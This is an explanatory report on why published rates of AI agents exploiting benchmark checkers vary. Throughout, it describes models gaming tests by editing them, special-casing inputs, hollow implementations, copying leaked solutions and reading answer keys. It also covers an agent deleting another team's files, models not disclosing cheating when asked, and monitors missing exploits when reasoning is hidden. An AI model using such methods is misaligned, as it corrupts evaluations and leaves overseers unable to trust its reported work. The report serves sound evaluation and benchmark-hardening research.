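# Why exploit rates vary so much across benchmarks with automated checkers

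## What automated checkers do and what counts as exploiting one

AI developers and outside evaluators use benchmarks to measure what AI systems can do. A benchmark is a collection of tasks with a rule for scoring each one. On most benchmarks in coding, cyber security and mathematics, a program called a checker (also a verifier, grader, scorer or oracle) applies that rule, because human graders are slow and expensive. The rule only approximates what the task's designer wanted, so an AI system can sometimes get credit without doing the work. An exploit is any case in which a system gets credit from the checker, or tries to, in a way the designer did not intend. Researchers mostly call this "reward hacking" or "cheating". The flaw that makes an exploit possible is called a loophole.

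Published exploit rates, usually the share of runs that contain an exploit, differ by a factor of a hundred or more. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on the same 25 scenarios in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), the nonprofit evaluator METR found that OpenAI's older model o3 tried an exploit in 0.7% of its runs on one suite of tasks and in every run on one task from another suite. For Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, Hamin and Edelman reported successful exploits in 0.3% of runs, while Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, found exploits in 37.1% of passing runs. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, built a tool that scored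 close to 100% on nine of ten popular benchmarks without solving any tasks. The tool's exploits were elicited, because its makers told it to look for them, while the models in the other three cases cheated spontaneously on ordinary tasks.

### One task from instruction to score

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes a simple coding task in which the agent has to fix a login system that lets people in when they leave the password field empty.

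The task text describes the bug the agent must repair. The environment is the machine the agent works on, normally a sandbox (an isolated virtual computer) with a copy of the project's code, a command line, and whatever files and network access the designer left available. The agent is a language model together with a scaffold, the software that passes the model's commands to the machine and returns the output. The agent reads files, edits them and runs programs, often over dozens of steps. The Cybench runs that Kouremetis and colleagues audited averaged about 56 tool calls per task. When the agent stops, the changes it made to the code are its submission.

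The checker then runs the tests on the changed code. Anthropic's sketch requires two tests, one that sends an empty password and one that sends no value, and each passes if the system refuses entry. The result is a pass or a fail. Because model outputs vary, evaluators usually run each task several times, and they keep a transcript of everything the model wrote and every command it issued in each run. The benchmark score is the share of passes. With this kind of checker, the transcript doesn't affect the score unless somebody reads it.

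SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, works much the same way, using real bug reports from open-source Python projects. A submission passes if it makes the failing tests pass and breaks none of the tests that passed before.

The designer of the login task wants a system that nobody can enter without a password, but the checker requires only that two tests pass. A patch that rejects the two tested inputs without fixing the faulty logic will pass, and the system might still accept a password that consists of a single space. More tests would narrow the gap between what the checker requires and what the designer wants, but they wouldn't close it, because no finite list of inputs covers everything the designer had in mind. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) treats this as one case of a general pattern, in which passing tests is a proxy for working code just as user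 ratings are a proxy for helpful conversation.

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) sets out two conditions for a sound benchmark. Outcome validity means that a pass indicates a completed task, a condition the login example fails. Task validity means that an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the skill being tested. A benchmark can lack task validity even when its checker is accurate. For example, τ-bench, which simulates customer service, includes requests that the agent should refuse, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The correct outcome is an unchanged database, which an agent also produces by returning empty responses. Such an agent passes 38% of the airline tasks, more than an agent built on GPT-4o.

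An agent can pass with a broken patch without exploiting the checker. For example, it can make an honest attempt to fix the login bug but overlook an edge case that the tests also miss. Honest mistakes and exploits both inflate the score, and a reviewer can only tell them apart by examining how the agent produced the patch.

### The main kinds of checker

Tests run the submitted code on chosen inputs and check whether it behaves as expected. Some benchmarks generate the inputs at random and compare the results with those of a reference program. Measured scores replace pass or fail with a number, such as a program's speed or the accuracy of a model the agent has trained. Designers use these scores where nobody knows the best possible answer.

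Two kinds of checker are typical of cyber security benchmarks. One checks for a flag, a secret string that the designer hides behind a vulnerability and the agent submits as proof of having broken in. The other, a state check, looks for an effect on a system. On CVE-Bench, for instance, agents attack a server that runs software with a known flaw, and the checker tests whether a particular file has appeared on the server or the server has stopped responding. State checks are also common outside security. A checker for a booking task can query the database for the reservation instead of relying on the agent's last message.

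Answer matching compares a final answer with a stored one. Some versions require the whole reply to match, while others search for the stored answer inside a longer reply, so a reply that lists every possible answer will pass. Checking for a flag is also answer matching, but with an answer that is very hard to guess.

Model graders are language models that judge a submission against written criteria. They can handle essays, research reports and other open-ended work, but their verdicts vary from run to run, evaluators have to calibrate them against human judgement, and a submission can contain text meant to influence their verdicts. By contrast, a proof checker such as Lean verifies that every step of a formally written proof follows from the axioms and the steps before it, but it cannot verify that the formal statement is the theorem the designer meant.

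Many benchmarks combine different kinds of checker. WebArena, a set of web-browsing tasks, uses a model grader, state checks and two forms of answer matching, so a single exploit rate for WebArena would average over all of them.

### Gaming the checker and using a leaked solution

Exploits come in two basic kinds. Hamin and Edelman of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards institute NIST, call them grader gaming and solution contamination. CAISI found both when it searched its old transcripts from SWE-bench Verified.

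OpenAI's o4-mini gamed the tests when fixing a bug in a library. The library contained an assertion, a line that halts the program if a condition is not met. The assertion sometimes failed when it should not have, because keys and values overlapped. The bug report suggested removing the duplicates, but o4-mini submitted a change that disabled the assertion instead. The tests passed, although the underlying problem remained.

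The other kind of exploit requires a solution leak, an answer that the agent can reach during the task. CAISI had left internet access on so that agents could install the software their tasks depended on. In two runs, o3 used the connection to look up a newer version of the library it was supposed to repair, in which human programmers had already fixed the bug. The more familiar worry is that benchmark answers have ended up in a model's training data, but a solution leak happens during the run, so it can affect a benchmark that is newer than the model.

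Gaming a checker and copying an answer require different repairs to a benchmark. Gaming gets a bad submission accepted, so a stricter checker can catch it. A copied fix may be correct, and a flag copied from a published walkthrough is identical to one the agent found itself, so no test of the submission can detect the copying. The evidence of copying is in the transcript, and the remedy is to block access to the answer.

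Some cases belong to both kinds. On a task to write a fast routine for a graphics chip, METR saw o3 find the correct output that the scoring program had already computed and return it as its own. The answer was leaked, but o3 took it from inside the running checker and also disabled part of the timing mechanism.

### Whose rules, and do failures count?

Researchers largely agree on the core idea of reward hacking. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, defines it as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent, and Wang and colleagues define it as maximising a score without performing the intended task. Researchers differ over whose standard determines what counts as a hack, and over whether a failed attempt counts.

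Hamin and Edelman define cheating by the evaluator's intent. A model cheats when it exploits a gap between what a task should measure and how the designers implemented it, and solves the task in a way that undermines the measurement. The model need not have broken any stated rule. CAISI's *Background* also leaves aside whether the model understood, or should have understood, that its solution was out of bounds. The reason for this standard is that a pass through a loophole is poor evidence of how the agent will do on real software, and it makes comparisons between models penalise the ones that keep to the spirit of the instructions.

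*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), instead defines cheating by the model's actions. A model cheats if it does something out of scope for the task, or something the rules forbid, to reach the goal by a shortcut. Each of the institute's cyber tasks has a defined scope, and going outside it counts as cheating even if it yields nothing.

So the same behaviour can raise one rate without affecting another. Several models edited the test files on SWE-bench Verified, which had no effect because the checker restores those files before it grades. A count of attempts includes those runs. CAISI describes them as unsuccessful cheating and excludes them from its headline percentages, which cover only successful solutions.

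Web search is harder to classify when the evaluator provides the tool. In the runs behind the 37.1% figure, Kouremetis and colleagues gave agents a search tool and no instruction against cheating. They counted a search for a published walkthrough as cheating and a search for a general technique as legitimate research. By the standard of the evaluator's intent, looking up a walkthrough is cheating even with a provided tool, since the challenge exists to measure hacking skill and a downloaded flag shows none. If cheating required breaking an explicit rule, hardly anything in those runs would count.

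Gray Swan uses an even broader definition, which according to Faisal includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of build files deleted a 9,100 MB item that another team was using. This is reckless, but it is different from fooling a checker, so a rate that includes it is not comparable to CAISI's.

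Some runs are hard to classify even with a settled definition. On a programming-contest task, o3 often assumed that the answers were somewhere on the machine and wrote code to read them, but no answers were there. METR still counted these runs as exploits because it thought the habit probably came from exploits in training. Another task allowed only a few operations, and models often used forbidden ones and scored very well. METR left this task out of its tally because it could not tell whether the models were bending the rules or had forgotten them. AISI's wording about forbidden actions seems to cover at least some of those runs.

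An unintended solution can also be better than the intended one. Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking problem on τ2-bench, the successor to τ-bench, after finding a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected answer. Anthropic treats this failure as a limitation of the evaluation.

None of these definitions requires an intent to deceive. The agent that passes 38% of the τ-bench airline tasks only returns empty responses, so it has no intentions. AISI's label does not necessarily imply deceptive intent either. When AISI questioned models afterwards, they often described the action as allowed, possibly because they had misunderstood the rules. Such a misunderstanding is plausible in cyber tasks, where the model is told to hack something and breaks the rules by hacking the wrong target.

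There is also evidence that models can be aware they are cheating. When METR asked o3 whether its plan for the graphics-chip task fitted the user's intention, o3 answered no all ten times, although on some other tasks it reliably answered yes. But a model that knows it is cheating may not try to hide it. The agents METR observed generally described their exploits accurately in the transcript.

The term "reward hacking" can mislead here. It comes from reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model receives a numerical reward for what it achieves. METR points out that a model under evaluation receives no reward for its score. METR interprets the cheating as a habit that the model learned in training, where cheating was rewarded, and carries over to benchmarks that resemble its training environments. If that is right, any exploit rate depends partly on how closely the benchmark resembles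 those environments, which outside evaluators seldom see.

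## How exploit rates are counted, and why one benchmark gets several

An exploit counts toward a published rate only if the task contains a loophole, the agent finds and uses it, the exploit works, and whoever reviews the runs notices it. Studies differ at each of these steps, sometimes on purpose, so the same benchmark can have a rate near zero in one paper and near 100% in another.

### The chain behind a rate

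For a single task, let L be 1 if there is a loophole and 0 if there isn't. Let f be the chance that the agent finds the loophole during a run, u the chance that it uses the loophole once it has found it, and s the chance that the exploit then earns credit. A run on that task contains a successful exploit with probability L × f × u × s. If evaluators run each of a benchmark's N tasks equally often, the expected exploit rate is the average of this product:

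exploit rate = (1/N) × Σ (L × f × u × s), summed over the N tasks

Suppose two invented benchmarks have 100 tasks each. On benchmark A, 10 tasks have loopholes, and on those tasks f is 0.5, u is 0.4 and s is 0.5. The exploit rate is 0.10 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 1%. On benchmark B, 60 tasks have loopholes, and f is 0.9, u is 0.6 and s is 0.9, which gives a rate of about 29%. B's rate is 29 times A's, although B has six times as many tasks with loopholes and its values of f, u and s are all less than double A's. A large gap between two published rates can therefore come from several smaller differences multiplied together.

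A study that counts attempts leaves s out of the product. A's rate then rises to 2% and B's to about 32%, so the ratio of B's rate to A's falls from 29 to 16, even though the agents' behavior is the same.

Multiplying the benchmark-wide averages of f, u and s can give the wrong answer, because the three chances may rise and fall together from task to task. Suppose a benchmark has two tasks with loopholes. One loophole is obvious and easy to use, so all three chances are 0.9, and the other is so obscure that all three are 0.1. Multiplying the chances within each task and then averaging gives a rate of 36.5%. Averaging first gives 0.5 for each chance, and the product is only 12.5%. A few tasks with conspicuous loopholes can therefore push a benchmark's rate far above that of its typical task.

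The exploit rate also depends on which runs are in the denominator. If an agent passes 20 of 100 runs, seven of them through exploits, its exploit rate is 7% over all runs and 35% over passing runs. The 37.1% that Kouremetis and colleagues found on Cybench is a share of passing runs, while CAISI's 0.3% is a share of all runs, so the two figures would differ even if both teams had reviewed the same transcripts.

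The hackable share, by contrast, counts a task as hackable if any attempt to exploit it succeeds, so making more attempts can only raise the share or leave it unchanged. If an exploit works in 10% of runs on a task, three attempts have a 27% chance of revealing it and twenty have an 88% chance. Researchers who measure the hackable share usually also tell the agent to look for exploits, which pushes u towards 1 and probably raises f.

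### Searching 1,860 tasks for loopholes

In the Terminal-Bench family of benchmarks, an agent uses a command line to configure a service, train a model or repair a program, and tests written for that task decide whether it succeeded. While reviewing tasks for one such benchmark, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues noticed that an agent could bypass more than 15% of the checkers. In *Terminal Wrench* (2026), they set out to catalogue tasks of this kind that models can pass by exploits.

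The researchers took 1,860 tasks from five public benchmarks and added a passage to each prompt telling the agent to look for ways to pass the checker without solving the task as intended. The first stage used several models and prompt versions over more than 40,000 runs, and found at least one exploit on each of 395 tasks. In the second stage, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 attacked those 395 tasks again, with more attempts at each. A language model classified the runs, and the researchers spot-checked its classifications by hand. This left 331 tasks with confirmed exploits.

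| Source benchmark | Tasks | Tasks with a confirmed exploit | Hackable share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 89 | 14 | 15.7% |
| Terminal-Bench (original) | 233 | 36 | 15.5% |
| Terminal-Bench-Pro | 200 | 48 | 24.0% |
| OpenThoughts-TB-dev | 70 | 9 | 12.9% |
| SETA | 1,376 | 241 | 17.5% |

The rows add up to more than 1,860 tasks because the benchmarks overlap. For example, the original Terminal-Bench and version 2.0 share 88 tasks. SETA, the largest by far, is a collection of automatically generated tasks.

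The shares differ by less than a factor of two. Most of the variation seen across the published literature disappears when the same researchers attack benchmarks with similar checkers, using the same models and prompt. This is some evidence that much of the variation comes from how people measure exploit rates, although five benchmarks of one type don't show how a coding benchmark would compare with a mathematics benchmark.

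The second stage ended with 6,289 runs on the confirmed tasks. The agents exploited the checker in 3,632 of them (58%), solved the task honestly in 1,216 and earned no credit in 1,441. The 58% covers only tasks where an exploit was already known to work, so it is not an exploit rate for the benchmarks as a whole.

The models also responded differently to the same instruction to find a shortcut. Gemini 3.1 Pro exploited the checker in 69% of runs and solved the task honestly in 38 of 2,163 runs. Claude Opus 4.6 exploited it in 45% and solved the task honestly in 1,027 of 2,462 runs. So even a direct request doesn't raise u to 1. Measuring the hackable share with one model can miss loopholes that another model would have used.

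Most of the exploits were unsophisticated. Bercovich and colleagues sorted the 3,632 exploit runs into overlapping categories, and 2,243 fell under "hollow implementation", work that passes the tests but contains no real logic. In 1,071 runs, agents fabricated the expected output without computing it, and in 849 they followed the instructions literally but violated their purpose. Tampering was less common. Agents replaced or altered system programs or standard libraries in 428 runs, changed shared data that the tests relied on in 322, and manipulated timers, counters or scores in 236. In 529 runs they read the checker's code or an answer key, although the researchers had not given them the code. The smaller categories include trivially simple methods that happened to pass (339 runs), dead code inserted to satisfy an automated scan of the program text (312), and weakened security reported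 as compliance (80).

*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from the same collection of attacks. In one task, an agent had to write a script to monitor the health of disks. Its script ignored the diagnostic data and judged each disk by its file name, which contained words such as "healthy" or "failing". In another, the agent had to write a program that clones a disk image. The agent instead gave the same file a second name, and the checker, which compared only contents, found two identical files.

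A task can also have several loopholes. On a SETA task about setting up a virtual display with three screen resolutions, agents passed by installing empty packages under the right names, by starting a dummy process that looked like the display server, and by replacing the program that reports the resolutions. Closing one of these loopholes leaves L at 1 and makes f only a little smaller.

### What the detector misses and what it wrongly flags

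Nobody can read 40,000 transcripts, so nearly all large studies use a language model to decide which runs contain an exploit. Bercovich and colleagues tested how well this works by having GPT-5.4 give each run a suspicion score between 0 and 1, and comparing the exploit runs with 2,352 honest runs by agents that had not been told to cheat. They prepared the exploit runs in three versions: complete, with the reasoning rewritten to remove any mention of hacking, and with all of the agent's commentary removed, leaving only its commands and their results.

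The usual summary of such a test is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen exploit run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. The AUC fell from 0.97 with full reasoning to 0.95 with rewritten reasoning and 0.92 with none. The share of exploits found fell much more. With the threshold set so that the detector wrongly flagged 5% of honest runs, it found 82% of the exploits with full reasoning, 62% with rewritten reasoning and 44% with none.

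An observed rate mixes both kinds of error:

observed rate = true rate × share of exploits caught + (1 − true rate) × share of honest runs wrongly flagged

On the invented benchmarks, a detector that catches 82% of exploits and wrongly flags 5% of everything else would report 5.8% for benchmark A, where the true rate is 1%, and 27% for benchmark B, where it is 29%. The 29-fold difference shrinks to less than fivefold, and about six in seven of the flags on A are false alarms. Without the reasoning, the detector would report 5.4% and 16%. The main source of error therefore shifts from false alarms to missed cases as exploits become more common.

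Detection is less accurate for some models than for others. With commentary removed, the AUC was 0.95 for GPT-5.4's exploits and 0.88 for Gemini 3.1 Pro's, so a comparison based on commands alone would tend to undercount Gemini's exploits relative to GPT-5.4's. The results with full reasoning are also probably better than a detector would achieve on spontaneous exploits, because an agent told to find a bypass has good reason to write openly about finding one.

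AISI met this problem on its own cyber tasks, where nobody had told the models to cheat. The models often wrote nothing about the cheating action in their reasoning. Opus 4.7, which adjusts how much it reasons before each step, rarely produced any reasoning for the step that the monitor had classed as cheating. Asking the models afterwards did not help much either, because their answers did not consistently disclose the cheating. AISI revised its monitor several times to reduce false alarms and tested it against cheating that staff had identified by hand. It describes the resulting rates as lower bounds, which is correct only if few false alarms remain.

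In CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025), three reviewer models read each transcript alongside a list of known risks for that benchmark and information about the intended solution. Each reviewer rates its confidence in its findings from 1 to 10, and CAISI counts a case if the average is at least 5. A separate label marks cheating that led directly to a solution, so CAISI can distinguish successes from attempts. Moving the threshold to 3 or 8 would presumably give a different rate for the same transcripts.

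Reading a sample by hand is no substitute when exploits are rare, as CAISI also warns. If 0.3% of runs contain an exploit, a reviewer who reads 100 random transcripts has only about a 26% chance of seeing one.

### Four numbers for Terminal-Bench 2.0

Terminal Wrench confirmed exploits on 14 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Two later papers by overlapping groups of researchers report the same campaign of attacks with different totals. They are by Zeng and colleagues and by Zhong, Segal and colleagues (*Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, 2026). However, all three papers count 3,632 exploit runs by the same three models.

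| Paper | Tasks audited | Hackable tasks | From SETA | From the other four benchmarks | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bercovich and colleagues | 1,860 | 331 | 241 | 90 | 14 of 89 |
| Zhong and colleagues | 1,968 | 323 | 238 | 85 | 13 of 89 |
| Zeng and colleagues | 1,860 | 409 | 238 | 171 | 47 of 89 |

The small gap between 331 and 323 seems to come from a slightly different final cut. The 1,968 is the same set of tasks with overlaps counted twice. Counting each task once would raise Zhong and colleagues' overall figure from 16% to 17%.

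The jump to 409 is harder to explain. The two later papers have nearly identical inclusion rules. Both use the same elicitation, give no access to the checker's source, use a language-model judge to discard honest solutions, and report a manual check of the first 49 environments that found no false positives. A looser definition of an exploit would also have raised the number of exploit runs, but that number stayed at 3,632. Double counting of shared tasks can't be the reason, because Terminal Wrench has only 107 hackable tasks outside SETA even with the overlaps counted twice, and the figure of 47 of 89 refers to a single benchmark anyway. Including every task exploited in the first stage can't account for the larger figure either, since there were only 395 of those.

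The remaining possibilities are that the 409 includes tasks whose exploits are not among the 3,632 runs, or that one of the totals is wrong. Zeng and colleagues describe no change of procedure that would settle it. Until someone does, 14 of 89 is the better-documented figure for what these three models achieved, because its tasks and transcripts are public.

It probably underestimates how many tasks have loopholes, however. Zhong and colleagues later ran a second set of attacks on 77 tasks from the first two versions of Terminal-Bench. Their audit had found exploits on 28 of these. In the second set, Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the three models in that audit, passed the checker on 43 of the 77 with three attempts per task and no hints. Some of those passes were honest solutions, but a judge estimated that only about a tenth of all passing attack runs were honest, which is probably too few to explain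 the difference. The increase from 28 to 43 suggests how much a hackable share can change when researchers attack the same tasks again.

The fourth number comes from BenchJack, the tool by Wang and colleagues, which got credit on nearly all 89 tasks. It seems to have done so mainly by attacking components that the tasks share, because a loophole in a shared component sets L to 1 for every task that uses the component. The exploits in Terminal Wrench are specific to individual tasks, so each one affects L for only one task.

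Zeng and colleagues tested how much exploit rates depend on whether a model knows about existing loopholes. They had newer models attack 102 unmodified Terminal-Bench tasks, both without hints and with descriptions of eight published attacks on the programs that the checker relies on. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 43.5% of attempts without hints and 88.2% with them, and the share of tasks on which it succeeded at least once rose from 68.6% to 99.0%. The loopholes were present in both conditions, so this model's difficulty was mostly in finding them. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in 23.2% of attempts with or without hints, which suggests that it was less willing or less able to carry out the attacks. These percentages don't describe Terminal-Bench as a whole, because the researchers had picked tasks that a weaker model could already exploit.

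The four numbers therefore measure different things about Terminal-Bench 2.0, apart from the 47, which is unexplained. None measures how often a model exploits the benchmark when asked to do the tasks normally. They also apply to an old version. Terminal-Bench has since reached version 4.0, which fixes some tasks and removes others that had become too easy.

### When the developer supplies the answer

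Public leaderboards add a complication because submitters control the scaffold around the model. Zhong and colleagues distinguish reward hacking, in which an agent exploits the checker using only the access a normal evaluation gives it, from developer-assisted cheating, in which the developer deliberately gives the agent answers or privileged information. If the answer is already in the prompt, f is 1 by construction, and the run is no evidence of whether the model would have looked for the answer itself.

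In *Detecting safety violations across many agent traces*, Stein, Brown and colleagues (2026) audited runs from nine benchmarks for both kinds of behaviour. Their tool, Meerkat, groups similar transcripts into clusters and then sends an agent to search the collection for violations. According to Zhong and colleagues' summary, the audit found both reward hacking by models and developer-assisted cheating. Searching across runs makes developer-assisted cheating easier to detect. A file of hints may look like ordinary documentation in one transcript, and only a comparison of many transcripts shows that every task came with a file that fitted its answer.

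A rate that pools exploits by the model with exploits by the developer can't be attributed to the model. Better checkers won't remove the developer's exploits, because a developer who controls the scaffold can supply a correct answer that any checker should accept. Zhong and colleagues see this as a problem of incentives and rules, and leave it outside their work on checkers.

Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard integrity update* makes the same distinction in different words. It uses "reward hacking" for the agent's behaviour and "cheating" for a submitter altering the benchmark to the agent's advantage or giving the agent task-specific information. AISI and CAISI use "cheating" for what models do, so the word can refer to a model's behaviour in one report and a submitter's in another. Terminal-Bench's maintainers planned to check submitted configurations automatically for violations by submitters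 and to have an AI judge review all passing runs for violations by agents.

The update also reports that the most common loophole for agents on the leaderboard is access to solutions on the internet. In Terminal Wrench, where agents were told to find a bypass, the most common exploit was an empty solution that passed the tests. An audit that tells agents to look for exploits can show which loopholes exist, but it is a poor guide to which ones models will use on ordinary runs.

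### Why a few tasks can carry a whole rate

Repeated runs on the same task tend to end the same way, because a model that exploits a conspicuous loophole once will probably do so again, and a task with no loophole can't be exploited however many times it is run. Ten runs on one task therefore provide much less information about the benchmark than one run on each of ten tasks.

Suppose an evaluator runs 100 tasks ten times each and finds exploits in 30 of the 1,000 runs, a rate of 3%. If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about 2% to 4%. But if all 30 exploits came from three tasks that the model exploited every time, the evidence would be three tasks out of 100, and the interval for similar tasks would be 0.6% to 8.5%. In general, with m runs per task and a correlation of ρ between runs on the same task, the variance of the rate is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would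 be with independent runs. In the three-task case ρ is close to 1, so the variance is about ten times as large and the error bars are about three times as wide.

In METR's tests on RE-Bench, a small suite of AI research tasks, o3 tried an exploit in 30.4% of its runs overall and in every run of one task. Leaving that task out, or running it more often than the others, would change the suite's figure even if the model stayed the same.

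Exploits can also cluster by model. On the 40 Cybench tasks that CAISI reviewed, four runs reached the solution through an online walkthrough or flag. Three were by GPT-5 and one was by o3, while the nine other models had none, so an average over all eleven describes none of them well. Four cases also give only a rough estimate, since even with independent runs the expected number could be anywhere between about one and ten.

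Wide error bars matter most when two rates look different. An interval based on runs can make a difference between two benchmarks seem reliable even when it depends on two or three tasks. Readers can check for this if a report gives the number of affected tasks as well as the number of affected runs, which is partly why the table of hackable shares above is useful.

### An estimate that ranges from 11 hours to more than 270

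METR measures what a model can do by giving it software tasks of many lengths and estimating the length at which its success rate falls to 50%. This length, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person, is the model's time horizon. In its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol before release, METR (2026) detected exploits at a higher rate than for any other public model it had tested with its standard agent scaffold. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the held-out tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

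METR normally counts such runs as failures, and doing so gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, well beyond the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours.

The last interval is so wide because the results are clustered by task. Few tasks in the suite are long enough to be informative about a model this capable, and discarding the exploits left no data on several of those tasks.

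None of the three treatments is right in principle, because a run that ends in an exploit doesn't show whether the model could have solved the task honestly. Counting the run as a failure probably understates what the model can do, and counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding it avoids bias only if the model exploits tasks regardless of their difficulty. If the model exploits tasks mainly when it is stuck, most of the discarded runs are ones it would have failed, and the estimate of its ability will be too high.

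The result also depends on how well METR detected exploits, because any it missed counted as honest successes under all three rules. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied and the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

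## Coding tasks checked by tests

Most coding benchmarks use a test suite as the checker. As with the login task, the suite tests only some of the program's behaviour.

Suppose a task asks for a function that recognises leap years. Years divisible by 4 are leap years, except for century years that are not divisible by 400. The agent can see tests for 2023, 2024 and 2000, and the designer holds back tests for 1900 and 2028. One submission stores the expected outputs, answering yes for 2000 and 2024 and no for every other year. Another is an honest attempt that misses the century exception and answers yes for every year divisible by 4.

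| Year | Test | Correct answer | Stored answers | Honest mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | visible | no | no | no |
| 2024 | visible | yes | yes | yes |
| 2000 | visible | yes | yes | yes |
| 1900 | held-out | no | no | **yes** |
| 2028 | held-out | yes | **no** | yes |

Both submissions pass every visible test and fail one held-out test (in bold). Neither receives credit, but the held-out results don't show which one was the exploit.

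The choice of held-out tests also affects which faults are caught. About 24% of years are leap years, so one random held-out year has a 24% chance of catching a function that stores the visible answers and otherwise returns no. Ten random years have a 94% chance of catching it. They have only a 7% chance of catching an honest mistake about the century rule, because that rule changes the answer in just three years out of every 400. A designer who cares about the rule has to include years such as 1900 deliberately.

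### Lines that run and requirements that hold

Programmers often judge a test suite by its line coverage, the share of the program's lines that run during the tests. A correct leap-year function fits on one line, so a single test for 2023 gives it full line coverage but checks almost nothing. The function with stored answers also has full line coverage, because the measure doesn't count code that the author never wrote.

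Coverage of the requirement is the share of required behaviours for which at least one test would fail if the program got that behaviour wrong. The leap-year rule has three parts (the rule for multiples of 4 and the exceptions for centuries and for multiples of 400), and the visible tests cover two of them. This kind of coverage is harder to measure because somebody has to work out what the requirement includes.

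*SWE-ABS* (2026), which strengthens SWE-bench's tests, addresses the two kinds of coverage separately. It traces code that a patch affects but no test runs, and generates tests that run it. Where the tests run the code but accept wrong behaviour, it writes plausible wrong patches that pass the existing suite, then adds tests that reject them.

SWE-bench is prone to both problems because its tests come from the code change that fixed the bug. The programmers were checking their own fix and had no reason to anticipate other solutions. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites earlier research that found that, on average, 7.8% of the passing patches from three systems on SWE-bench Verified were wrong. *UTBoost* (2025) generated extra tests and found thin suites on 26 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 23 in the smaller SWE-bench Lite. The new tests rejected 92 of 584 passing patches (16%) on the Verified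 tasks and 170 of 599 (28%) on the Lite tasks. These shares are higher than 7.8% partly because they cover only tasks with suites already known to be thin. None of these counts separates exploits from honest mistakes, but they show how easily thin tests can pass either, including the hollow implementations that were so common in Terminal Wrench.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tries to measure how much room tests leave for exploits by subtracting an agent's pass rate on held-out tests from its pass rate on visible ones. Its 30 tasks range from a parser for a data format to an operating-system kernel. The visible tests check features one at a time, and the held-out tests combine them. For a database, the visible tests check joining tables and grouping rows separately, while a held-out query may need both. Agents passed nearly all the visible tests across the tasks, but the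 largest gap was 21 percentage points on tasks under 10,000 lines of code and 100 points on tasks over 25,000. In one case, an agent's "compiler" was a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs.

Zhao and colleagues interpret any gap as reward hacking, which seems too broad. An agent that builds every feature honestly but can't make them work together will show the same kind of gap as one that memorises the tests. Weaker models also had larger gaps, as one would expect if lack of skill caused much of the gap. So the gap is a good measure of how far visible tests overstate a program's quality, but it isn't an exploit rate.

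### ImpossibleBench: tests that contradict the task

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changes the tests in coding benchmarks so that no honest solution can pass, which lets researchers count exploits without judging anyone's intentions. It uses 103 hard programming-contest problems from LiveCodeBench and 349 bug fixes from SWE-bench Verified. Claude Sonnet 4 altered the tests for each task in two ways. In the one-off version, one expected value is wrong. For example, a test expects 3 where the right answer is 2. In the conflicting version, an added assertion contradicts an existing one, so no consistent program can satisfy both.

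The instructions told agents to stop if they found a flawed test and not to modify the tests. An agent that passes has therefore violated either the specification or the rule about tests. Nearly every task has a loophole, so the exploit rate measures how often agents find one and use it successfully. The rate doesn't predict what the same model would do on solvable tasks, where it could pass honestly.

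On the one-off version of SWE-bench, GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks, Claude Sonnet 3.7 70%, Claude Opus 4.1 54%, Claude Sonnet 4 48% and o3 39%. On the conflicting version, GPT-5 passed 54%, Opus 4.1 50% and o3 49%. GPT-5 passed far fewer tasks on LiveCodeBench, with 2.9% on the one-off version and 1% on the conflicting version, but o3 still passed 33% on the conflicting version.

Some of the altered tests are broken. On SWE-bench, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini kept an altered test only if both the original fix and an empty patch failed it. This check removes tests that either patch can still pass, but it keeps test files that crash, because both patches fail those too. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), which reused the benchmark, left out 54 of 348 one-off tasks and 66 of 348 conflicting ones because the altered file didn't compile, crashed on loading or lacked a file it needed. An agent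 that doesn't edit the test files has little chance of passing such a task, so the original exploit rates are probably somewhat too low for such agents.

#### How the models passed

The models used four kinds of exploit. Some edited the tests. Some wrote code that checked for the test's input and returned the expected output. Others wrote code that recorded earlier calls and returned a different output for the same input the second time, or code that returned an object that counts as equal to whatever the test compares it with.

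Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79% of their exploits on the conflicting version of SWE-bench. GPT-5 and o3 used each of the four exploit methods in more than 14% of theirs. On the one-off version, OpenAI's models mostly special-cased, probably because one special case is enough to satisfy one wrong expected value.

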